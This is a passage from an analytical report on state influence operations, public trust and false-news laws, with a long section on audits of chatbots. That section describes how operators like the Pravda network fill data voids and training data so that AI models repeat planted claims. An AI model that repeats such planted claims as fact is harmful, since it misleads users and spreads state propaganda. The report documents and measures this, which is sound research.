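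In April 2026, The Intercept identified two newer news sites with links to Pentagon contractors. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2022 analysis, then found seven such sites, including those two. The sites disclose US government funding but no longer name the military, and their social media profiles often disclose nothing. They apparently gain readers through paid advertising. Entorno Diario, aimed at Latin America, got more than 56 million views from 227 posts in Spanish, or about 250,000 per post. Its English-language account posted similar material, apparently without paying to promote it, and averaged 18 views per post. General Dynamics Information Technology, which ran the military's original network of foreign-language sites from 2008, was buying Google advertisements for all seven. This connects the sites to the older programme but doesn't prove who directs them.

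Most of Entorno Diario's content was accurate. DiResta checked 42 articles and found one major factual error. The slant came from the selection of stories. About 70 per cent of 553 recovered articles mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none seemed to portray Chinese involvement in the region favourably. She found no specific foreign campaign that had prompted the site.

Readers were suspicious but usually blamed the wrong people. Some asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check individual claims, but it could do this without identifying who had paid for the article. One reader suspected that an Arabic-language sister site was "Zionist", while others attributed Entorno Diario's posts to bot farms defending a government. Across the network, DiResta found only one user who correctly identified American funding. If covert sponsorship lowers trust, people may therefore lose trust in governments and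 outlets that had nothing to do with it.

The Iran Disinformation Project damaged its own standing more directly. The US State Department funded it to counter propaganda from Tehran, but in 2019 the project's Twitter account attacked American journalists, academics and human rights researchers, accusing them of speaking for the Iranian government. The targets soon drew attention to the department's funding, which it suspended at the end of May 2019. This is how link 3 could work in practice, with a government treating its critics as part of the enemy's campaign. Public criticism also interrupted the loop by quickly ending the funding. No one appears to have measured whether readers' trust in the State Department changed.

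### A fake video during an air strike

On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran between 11.17 and 12.18 local time. At 12.05 an account on X posted a video that appeared to show the explosion at the prison entrance. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) concluded that the video was AI-generated. The first genuine footage of the damage they found on X appeared at 12.06. International news outlets republished the AI-generated video before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12.36, the network of accounts that had posted the video told people that the area was safe and urged them to free the prisoners.

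The network, which Citizen Lab named PRISONBREAK, had more than 50 accounts. Its operators created them all in 2023 but published 99.5 per cent of their posts after January 2025. Most posts attracted little genuine engagement. One call to free the prisoners received 46,000 views, but the campaign failed to bring a crowd to the prison.

Fittarelli and colleagues compared possible operators against the evidence. The fake video appeared so quickly that it suggested the operator knew about the strike in advance. The posting hours matched a working day in Israel's time zone, and the network promoted an account calling for friendship between Israelis and Iranians. The researchers judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with it, that American involvement was possible, and that another government was unlikely. They could not identify the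 operator conclusively without data that X holds.

The campaign followed Israel's military plans more closely than it followed any Iranian false story. Under the security dilemma theory, that counts against treating it as a response to Iranian disinformation, although Iran has run its own influence operations. The network also fabricated BBC Persian reports, including one about officials fleeing the country. Iranians who discovered the forgery might trust the real BBC Persian less, and the government could more easily dismiss genuine footage of a later attack. Citizen Lab did not survey Iranians, so both effects are conjectures.

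### Open rebuttal and the missing measurements

A government can also respond under its own name. In September 2025, the French foreign ministry responded to attacks on France by Russian and other foreign accounts by opening an X account called French Response. The account answers false or hostile claims about France, often with mockery. Readers can see who is speaking and discount the message accordingly, so the ministry avoids the further loss of trust that comes when people discover a hidden sponsor. It can still lose credibility by getting a fact wrong, and a sarcastic reply may introduce the account's followers to a claim they would never have seen.

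Likes and views can't show whether French Response raises or lowers trust, because the people who applaud it may have trusted the ministry already. A useful test would survey similar people before and after some of them saw its replies. None of the investigations of the covert campaigns made such a comparison either. The records therefore show that governments run counter-campaigns, but link 3 remains almost untested.

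The closest measurement of how exposing a covert operation affects trust comes from a vaccination drive that the CIA used as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. When Pakistanis learned of this in 2011, the Taliban used the news to attack vaccines. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared districts before and after the disclosure. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of additional support for Islamist parties. Exposing a covert operation can therefore reduce trust enough to change behaviour, and an opponent can exploit the truth about it. But the study can't fully separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the Taliban's campaign, and the effect of exposing covert social media accounts may differ from that of exposing a fake medical programme.

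### Whether to publicise weak operations

If exposure can help an opponent, investigators have to decide which operations to publicise. In *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat*, Belogolova, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue that officials who exaggerate foreign propaganda mainly help the governments that produce it. They say exaggeration spreads the original falsehood and encourages people to think that foreigners control their politicians and that fellow citizens who disagree are repeating an enemy's lines. The boasts that Doppelganger's contractor made to its Kremlin funders support part of this argument.

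Small operations can receive a lot of attention. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to produce posts against American data centres. PC Gamer, a gaming magazine, covered the operation in *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, with a headline that also said it had achieved "basically nothing". That headline was more responsible than an alarming one, but most of its readers had probably never seen the posts.

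Some operators seem to want the attention of fact-checkers. Citydesk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes Operation Overload, which produces fake videos bearing the logos of real news outlets, partly, it seems, to waste the time of the institutions that have to debunk them. Joseph Bodnar, a researcher who studied the operation, said it succeeds if one video in 100 finds an audience. He also thought that a person fooled by a video with an outlet's logo would doubt that outlet's next video. By this account, debunking all 100 videos uses up resources and draws attention to 99 that would otherwise have found no audience.

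The argument for publicizing covert campaigns is that silence doesn't stop a story that already has influential promoters. Belogolova and colleagues themselves warn that playing down the threat leaves the public unprepared. Fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 Zelenskyy stories, often within days, yet posts on X supporting the corruption theme outnumbered posts debunking it by more than 27 to 1. Because relatively few posts on X repeated the fact-checks, the fact-checks are unlikely to have done much to spread the stories or to stop them.

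Exposure can also change what institutions do, even if it persuades few readers. It seems to work best on organisations that have a reputation to protect. Middle East Monitor took down the invented journalists' author pages, and the Pentagon reviewed its methods. But DC Weekly's operators built new sites, and Storm-1516 has continued for three years since researchers first described it.

The two sides disagree less about operations that already have a large audience. If a false post has 500 views and a newspaper with a million readers debunks it, at least 99.95 per cent of those readers learn of the claim from the newspaper. Investigators could instead tell the platform and any outlet the operators are impersonating, and later publish the operators' methods without repeating the claim. A rebuttal of a story that already makes up 8 per cent of talk about a president introduces the story to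 far fewer people. But a Storm-1516 story gets most of its attention in the first week, so investigators who wait to see which of 100 fakes takes off may publish their rebuttal after most people have stopped talking about it.

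## Audits of chatbots that repeat planted or mistaken claims

Until someone publishes a rebuttal to a new fake, a person or chatbot searching the web for it may find only the fake. Researchers test this by asking chatbots about known false claims and counting how many answers repeat them. These audits provide evidence mainly about link 1. They don't include user surveys, so they can't show whether a bad answer lowers anyone's trust.

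### Training data and live search

Planted text can enter an AI answer through training or live search. In training, a developer collects billions of web pages and adjusts a model until it predicts their text well. A claim that appears on many of those pages can shape answers months later, as in Bos and Bosi's model of retraining, and the user sees no source. In live search, the chatbot queries a search engine and writes an answer from some of the results, so a new page can affect answers within hours of being published.

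Live search is easiest to exploit in a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists yet. An operator can create one by inventing a name and publishing a story about it. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor, Jepp Hansen, had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor, but *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, notes that the name had previously belonged only to an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant. The world's press had covered the massacre in Bucha heavily, and when NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about it, all but the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

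The best evidence on training data concerns official media rather than invented stories. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese newspaper articles that the Communist Party had scripted and articles from an official app. They found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training set shared long passages with this material, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

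Waight and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on 6,400 scripted articles. When they asked it in Chinese about Chinese politics, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, which could partly reflect what ordinary Chinese writers think. But across 37 countries, the models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues believe governments have so far had this influence without intending it.

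### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of assaulting a former pupil. Shalev (2026) says in the newsletter article *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* that the account's operators had opened it in September under a real man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it. The real man said he was not the person in the video.

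More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 21 October the research company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the stories of Zelenskyy's luxury purchases. In 2024 Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. Darren Linvill found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the operation's earlier work. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, judged that AI had probably generated the video.

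Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. The story was too new to be in the tools' training data, so they almost certainly found it through live search. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, but a useful answer also had to say that the accusation came from a fabricated video, which few reliable pages had yet reported.

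In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the story the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first claim is plausible, but the second is unverified because nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that day, and the only known audience is the one on X. Brandt also doubts that the operators were targeting chatbots, so any help the chatbots gave them may have been accidental.

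The federal government did little to fill the gap. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections but did not respond to questions about this one. Copies were still circulating a week after the first post. Interviewed in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, says that the government has dismantled much of its support for local election officials. He adds that many officials would now refuse that support, partly because the administration itself has spread falsehoods about elections. If he is right, official falsehoods have weakened the state's ability to respond to foreign ones, which is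 a form of link 4 that doesn't depend on voters.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network looks more like a deliberate attempt to influence AI. According to Sadeghi, in 2025 it had about 150 websites, which published tens of thousands of articles a week copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Italian news site Decode39 reports that it had nearly 300 sites by 2026. NewsGuard believes the operators care less about reaching human readers than about filling search results and training data, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time.

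Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites were cited in 34 responses, but only four of these used the citation to support disinformation. The citations came from very specific prompts, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories that closely matched Pravda stories. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts, and conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they find nothing better.

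Their results make it unlikely that the network has corrupted chatbots' answers in general. They don't show that its operators failed to plant particular claims, because filling a data void is one way to plant a claim. The Jepp Hansen story was a deliberate fabrication that filled such a void. The two explanations imply different remedies. If the sites were the problem, removing them from search results would help. But in May 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites and still repeated the same stories from other propaganda sites. This finding favours Alyukov and colleagues' proposal to publish more reliable material on neglected subjects, although nobody can do that in advance for a story about an invented person.

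### Why the audits disagree

Several other audits found failure rates between these two or slightly above them. They include NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), a joint test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and a study by the British think tank Demos, described in Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Demos took its claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin.

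| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, mid-2024 | 19 Storm-1516 claims, 10 chatbots | 32% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, 10 chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims, 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, 10 chatbots | 35% repeated the claim |
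| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, 6 chatbots | About 25% did not properly debunk it |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group, 5 models | 17% served the group's propaganda |

Much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. In 2024 NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts as a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. The responses to these prompts show how easily a propagandist can use a chatbot, but not what an ordinary reader learns from one. Half of the questions in the NPR test were worded as if the falsehood were true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Google objected that such questions are rare. None of these audits sampled real users' questions, so a 25 per cent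 failure rate doesn't mean that a quarter of chatbots' answers about the news are false.

Auditors also count repetition differently. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that, of 570 responses in 2024, 152 repeated a falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Leaving out the responses with disclaimers lowers the rate from 32 to 27 per cent. In the Demos study, a further 31 per cent of responses discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and counting these as failures would bring the failure rate to nearly half. Some disclaimers are of little use. Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

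Results also depend on which model is tested and when. OpenAI complained that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers. NewsGuard's audits use so few claims that one widely repeated falsehood can move the overall rate by several points, and the rate also varies with the news. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20 per cent of the time that month and declined to answer 5 per cent of the time. The combined figure of 25 per cent was down from 40 per cent in June, when there was heavy breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran.

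NewsGuard's best-known finding is that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims nearly doubled, from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. This is less alarming given that a comparison ending in July 2025 would have shown almost no change. Chatbots also declined to answer 31 per cent of questions in August 2024 but none a year later, after they had gained live search. If all the remaining answers debunked the false claims, debunks rose too, from 51 to 65 per cent. Live search therefore seems to have led chatbots to answer questions they would once have declined, which increased both false claims and corrections.

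### Images and video

Chatbots are much better at rejecting familiar falsehoods in text than at recognising fake images. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. Researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by non-citizens, based on election deniers' social media feeds. None endorsed the claims, even under pressure, but they made small factual errors. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

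The researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive election media, and every tool produced convincing examples. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box, and another showed a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. The chatbots still failed after California began requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and offer free detection tools. By October, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and ChatGPT had switched to cartoons for prompts about election fraud.

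These tests used fakes, so they measure how often chatbots pass a fake as real but not how often they call a real image fake. The second mistake matters more for the liar's dividend. Suppose a chatbot checks 1,000 war videos, 900 of them genuine. If it flags 60 of the 100 fakes and 10 per cent of the genuine videos, 90 of its 150 "fake" verdicts (60 per cent) are wrong. An army that falsely denied a real attack could then cite the chatbot as a seemingly neutral source. New war footage is especially hard to check because news agencies may not yet have published a verified copy for the chatbot to find. Asking a chatbot where a picture first appeared is therefore safer than asking whether it looks real, provided the user opens the sources.

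### What governments do about AI answers

Some people who promote Russia's views talk openly about influencing AI. Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, whom the EU links to Storm-1516, telling a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In 2023 President Vladimir Putin complained that Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and promised more investment in Russian AI. Each side can therefore call its own efforts a defence against the other's models, as in Farrell and Schneier's security dilemma.

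Governments may soon be able to buy this kind of influence. A growing industry called generative engine optimisation helps companies get their brands into AI answers by writing pages for chatbots to retrieve and editing sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Demos warns that a state could use the same methods, though it has not accused these firms of working for states. The Foundation to Battle Injustice already surrounds its articles with technical details that make AI tools treat it as a genuine charity.

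Ordinary state media can have a similar effect because it is free to read. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a widely used collection of web text for state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets' share of the English pages they found rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, mostly because independent outlets' pages became scarcer. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages in the collection, so government-controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to about 0.01 per cent. The sharpest change came in late 2024, when many independent outlets began to block the programs that collect training data. Newspapers that block these programs to protect their income leave a larger share of the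 remaining text to governments.

The shares are much larger in smaller languages. State media supplies 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the collection and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, more than half of them from controlled outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues also tested live retrieval with questions about territorial disputes. When they gave the models articles from a country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

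*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They justify this partly by citing the EU's ban on several Russian outlets and Latvia's blocking of websites, so government restrictions on broadcasters and websites now also influence what a model learns. Filtering by website has limits, because in Waight and colleagues' Chinese data only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. PISM's *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), from a Polish foreign policy institute, calls for an EU law requiring outside audits of training data, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Such audits could expose planted text, but they could also let officials decide which political views count as contamination.

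Iceland tried to provide reliable text instead. Before its referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU, the state helped to fund a question-answering service that the University of Iceland runs independently. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared answers based on the service's own expert articles with answers based on the open web. Experts objected to at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Instructing the model to prefer trusted sites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12 to 21 per cent, and the model never cited the national broadcaster. The expert articles were more trustworthy but dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often lacked the information needed to answer questions about current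 events. When the articles were insufficient, the model declined to answer.

### Whether AI answers feed the loop or slow it

An AI answer strengthens link 1 only if it misleads people more than the source they would otherwise have used. NPR compared chatbots with the first page of results from four search engines. The chatbots left false claims entirely unchallenged less often than the search results did, so people who switch from search to chatbots may be better protected. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Microsoft later removed the summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent it, but similar questions may still produce misleading summaries.

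Chatbots do best once fact-checkers and journalists have covered a claim. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99 per cent of the sources chatbots cited were credible in a test on claims, mostly older ones, that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had examined. Chatbots can also find a correction that exists only in Turkish and summarise it in English. AI could therefore help counter disinformation by bringing rebuttals to people who never visit the sites that published them. But a published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The British charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it had fact-checked the claims.

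The effect therefore depends partly on when people ask. Most of the extra searches for the Zelenskyy stories came in the first week, when some fact-checks may not have appeared yet. It also depends on the language they use. People from a country with a controlled press are more likely to get an answer that favours their government if they ask about it in that country's language. Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have also quoted chatbots' answers to support unfounded stories. If those articles enter search results or training data, a government's claim can return to the public with what looks like independent confirmation.

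Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when information is scarce, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest similar warnings for search engines. The Icelandic service shows that a model can decline to answer when its sources fall short. A warning or refusal would have kept Gemini and Copilot from repeating the accusation against Talarico on the first morning. But a chatbot that declines to answer can't correct someone who has already seen the video, so chatbots would need to replace refusals with a clear rebuttal as soon as reliable reports appeared.

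## Surveys and cross-country records of trust and restriction

If each round of the loop leaves more distrust than the last, trust should fall, and the falls should get larger. The longest comparable record is an annual online survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, which asks people in dozens of countries whether they trust most news most of the time. On average, 44 per cent said they did in 2018, 38 per cent in early 2020 and 44 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic. The figure fell to 40 per cent in 2023, and *Digital News Report 2025* (2025) found it unchanged two years later. In 2026 it fell to 37 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 2015. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports falls in 29 of the 48 markets, with the sharpest in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Trust held steady or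 rose in the other 19.

This doesn't fit well with a spiral that began when generative AI spread in 2023. Trust stayed flat while the tools improved rapidly, and the record low is only one point below the figure for 2020. The drop in 2026 could be the start of a worse decline, but a single year of data isn't enough to show that.

Trust in news varies far more between countries than from year to year. In 2025, 67 per cent of Finns trusted the news, compared with 22 per cent of Greeks and Hungarians, according to the European Federation of Journalists (2025). Trust had fallen by 15 points in Germany and 16 in Britain since 2015. *Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level in a decade*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, puts the British figure for 2026 at 30 per cent, down five points in a year. But it had already fallen to 28 per cent in 2020, after years of argument over Brexit. In the same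 survey, trust fell by 16 points in Hong Kong and 15 in Chile, both of which had just been through mass protests. Political upheaval can evidently reduce trust by this much in one year, and nobody has yet shown that AI has done so in three.

Average trust in news can also fall without anyone changing their mind about any outlet. Suppose 50 per cent of people who mainly use news websites trust the news, but only 30 per cent of those who mainly use social media do. If the share relying on social media grows from 40 to 55 per cent, average trust falls from 42 to 39 per cent. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), from a network of investigative journalists, predicts that trust will keep falling because people are moving to social media and chatbots for news.

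Some measures of trust in governments and elections have risen. In the European Commission's spring 2025 Eurobarometer survey, 52 per cent of people in the EU said they tended to trust the EU, the highest share since 2007. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 88 per cent of voters thought officials had run the 2024 election well, up from 59 per cent after the 2020 election. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figure rose from 21 to 93 per cent. Russian operators were active in 2024 and AI tools were widely available, but confidence rose because the side that had doubted the count won. Swings of that size make it hard to detect any effect of fakes on confidence in elections.

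### Worry, reported exposure and measured exposure

Far more people worry about fakes than remember seeing one. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 58 per cent of respondents were concerned about telling true from false in online news, including 73 per cent in the United States and 46 per cent in western Europe. Respondents named national politicians and online influencers as the biggest threat equally often (47 per cent each). When a minister warns the public about disinformation, many listeners therefore already see politicians as a main source of it.

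Tvesha Sippy and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, surveyed 1,403 British adults about deepfakes in a study published in 2024. About 90 per cent were concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Some 34 per cent said they had seen one of a politician, but only about 6 per cent recalled a selection of well-known British political deepfakes. The last two figures may differ because people had seen other fakes, forgotten these ones or mistaken genuine clips for fakes. A survey can't separate these explanations, because it records only what people think they saw.

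To measure exposure, someone must establish what was fake and how many people saw it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this for Britain. It analyses 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 on content that AI had made or altered, or might have. Such content accounted for 24 per cent of Full Fact's checks in that period, compared with 8 per cent a year earlier. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, and almost certain in another 13.

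The 112 items drew tens of millions of views, and 22 passed a million. A total of 100 million would be fewer than two views per person in Britain over 15 months, and some viewers were abroad. The true audience was larger, because platforms withhold data and Full Fact checks only a fraction of what circulates. Full Fact also chooses claims that are popular or potentially harmful, so the threefold rise in AI's share of its work doesn't show that AI's share of all falsehoods tripled.

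AI-made content is much more common than AI-made falsehoods about public affairs. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research, reported by the *Guardian*, in which more than 20 per cent of the videos YouTube showed to new users were "AI slop", or low-quality AI-made material. People who see a lot of it may come to doubt real footage, even if none of the slop was meant to mislead voters.

### What the British fakes were likely to do

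To judge the risk of harm, the researchers asked in turn whether each item leaves people with a substantially false understanding, whether acting on that understanding would have serious consequences, whether enough people believe it, and whether those people are able and motivated to act. They found that 46 of the 112 items could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to someone's health. Each of the other 66 failed to meet one of the four criteria.

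| Why specific harm was unlikely | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The main point was true | 17 | An AI image of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when US forces really had seized him |
| Little would follow from believing it | 19 | Fake pictures of Rishi Sunak, no longer prime minister, in a hospital bed |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, with 1.8 million views and overwhelmingly sceptical replies |
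| Believers couldn't act on it or had no reason to | 6 | An image of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire |

View counts are a bad guide to danger. More than half of the items with over a million views had little or no potential for specific harm, while a fake video of a Conservative MP, George Freeman, defecting to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. AI errors can also mislead officials without any disinformation campaign. The head of West Midlands Police apologised in January 2026 after an AI error was included in the case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv's football supporters.

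The potential for harm is a forecast based on what similar claims have done before. The researchers thought only one fake could have directly triggered sustained abuse of a particular person, a survivor of the Bondi Beach shooting, and they had no evidence that it had damaged his health. They also counted 94 of the 112 items as adding to the public's reasons to distrust information, but this follows from their definition of a substantially false claim, and they didn't measure anyone's trust.

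The most common subject could nevertheless affect trust in government. Thirty items showed ministers or other authorities announcing invented charges, such as fees for airport toilets, or invented limits on freedom, such as a cap of two flights a year. Many imitated the voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and seemed aimed at people who already distrusted the government. Such fakes can lower trust without any state response, bypassing links 2 and 3. Their near-identical format suggests one operation or several copycats, and at least some were probably made to earn advertising income.

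Repeated claims may have effects that a single fake does not. The political scientists Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof studied Merseyside, where many people stopped buying the *Sun* after its false coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster. Attitudes to the EU became more favourable there than in comparable places where people kept reading the strongly Eurosceptic paper. This is good evidence that a source can shift opinion over decades, but it may not apply to anonymous Facebook accounts, which people don't usually read every day as they did the *Sun*.

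### Distrustful people may see more fakes

Surveys often find that people who believe disinformation is widespread have less confidence in democracy. Erik Nisbet and colleagues surveyed 2,474 Americans for a study published in 2021, and those who thought election misinformation had more influence on other people were less satisfied with electoral democracy in the US. This association doesn't establish that fear of misinformation lowers confidence in elections, because people who already think poorly of the political system may be readier to believe that misinformation has influenced others.

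This reverse causation can be strong even when people see the same content. Suppose two people each watch 100 genuine clips and one fake. The trusting one mistakes 1 per cent of genuine clips for fakes and has a 50 per cent chance of spotting the real fake, so she reports 1.5 fakes on average. The distrustful one mistakes 10 per cent of genuine clips for fakes and has a 70 per cent chance of spotting the real one, so he reports an average of 10.7. A survey would record him as seeing about seven times as many fakes, which could be misread as evidence that seeing more fakes had caused his distrust.

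A panel study questions the same people more than once, so researchers can take people who had equal trust at the start and test whether those who perceived more interference lost more trust later. They can also test whether people with less trust at the start perceived more interference later. A panel study still can't rule out a third cause, such as a preferred party's election loss between the two surveys, that makes people both more suspicious and less trusting.

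The panel evidence closest to the loop concerns false beliefs and media trust rather than foreign interference. Sebastián Valenzuela and colleagues surveyed Chileans three times between 2017 and 2019. People who believed more dubious claims tended to trust the news media less later, and people with lower trust tended to believe more dubious claims later. Both relationships were weak, and the researchers concluded that the data did not show a downward spiral. The combined effect of the two links is the product of their strengths, so very little of any initial change would carry through both.

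Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues combined surveys before and after the 2018 American midterm elections with records of the websites people had visited, so they didn't have to rely on people's memory. Exposure to fake news sites predicted lower trust in mainstream media, but among moderates and conservatives it also predicted higher trust in political institutions, which Republicans then controlled. False content can thus push trust in the press and trust in the state in opposite directions. Both surveys predate generative AI, and neither covered a state response to disinformation.

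Researchers still need a panel of this kind on belief in foreign interference specifically, one that asks about confidence in the vote count before and after an official attribution. The experiment in which an alarmist article slightly lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy gives some reason to expect an effect, but it measured people only once, right after they read the article.

### Laws against false news

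Laws against false or misleading information multiplied well before generative AI. *Chilling Legislation* (Lim and Bradshaw, 2023) identifies 105 such laws that 78 countries passed or amended between 2011 and 2022. Of these, 14 date from 2011 to 2015, 19 from 2018, 36 from 2020, during the pandemic, and four from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023 more than half of the world's countries had such a law, up from less than a fifth in 2016.

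So the biggest wave of laws can't have been a response to AI fakes. The wave is still relevant to link 2 because it shows governments reacting to fear of false content with compulsion, and it left them with powers they can now use against AI content or anything they call fake. Counts vary with the definition. GIGA (2024), a German research institute, counts 91 laws from 2019 to 2023, while Lim and Bradshaw count 91 from 2016 to 2022, only 58 of them from 2019 onwards.

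Most of the laws target content, and many are vague. *Most "Fake News" Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good* (2024), from the news and technology research centre CNTI, reports that fewer than a quarter of the laws and bills it studied define fake news. According to Nieman Lab, the study covered 32 policies in 31 countries, 12 of which were democracies. Fourteen of the policies let the government decide what is false, and the other 18 don't say who decides, which leaves it to the government by default. The longest prison term was 20 years, in Zimbabwe.

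The Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group, takes a census of imprisoned journalists each year. Its figures, which Lim and Bradshaw cite, show that governments imprisoned 22 journalists on false-news charges from 2011 to 2015 and 225 from 2016 to 2022, an increase from about four a year to 32. In 2022, 39 journalists were in prison on such charges, nearly a tenth of all imprisoned journalists. If the multi-year totals are sums of the annual censuses, a reporter held for three years is counted three times.

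A few governments account for much of the increase. In 2018 Egypt held 19 journalists on such charges, while Cameroon, Rwanda, China and Morocco together held nine. Governments can also prosecute journalists without passing a new law. Iran often uses old defamation laws, and Malaysia repealed its false-news law but still uses older ones. A count of new laws therefore misses some of the harshest states and includes others that rarely prosecute anyone.

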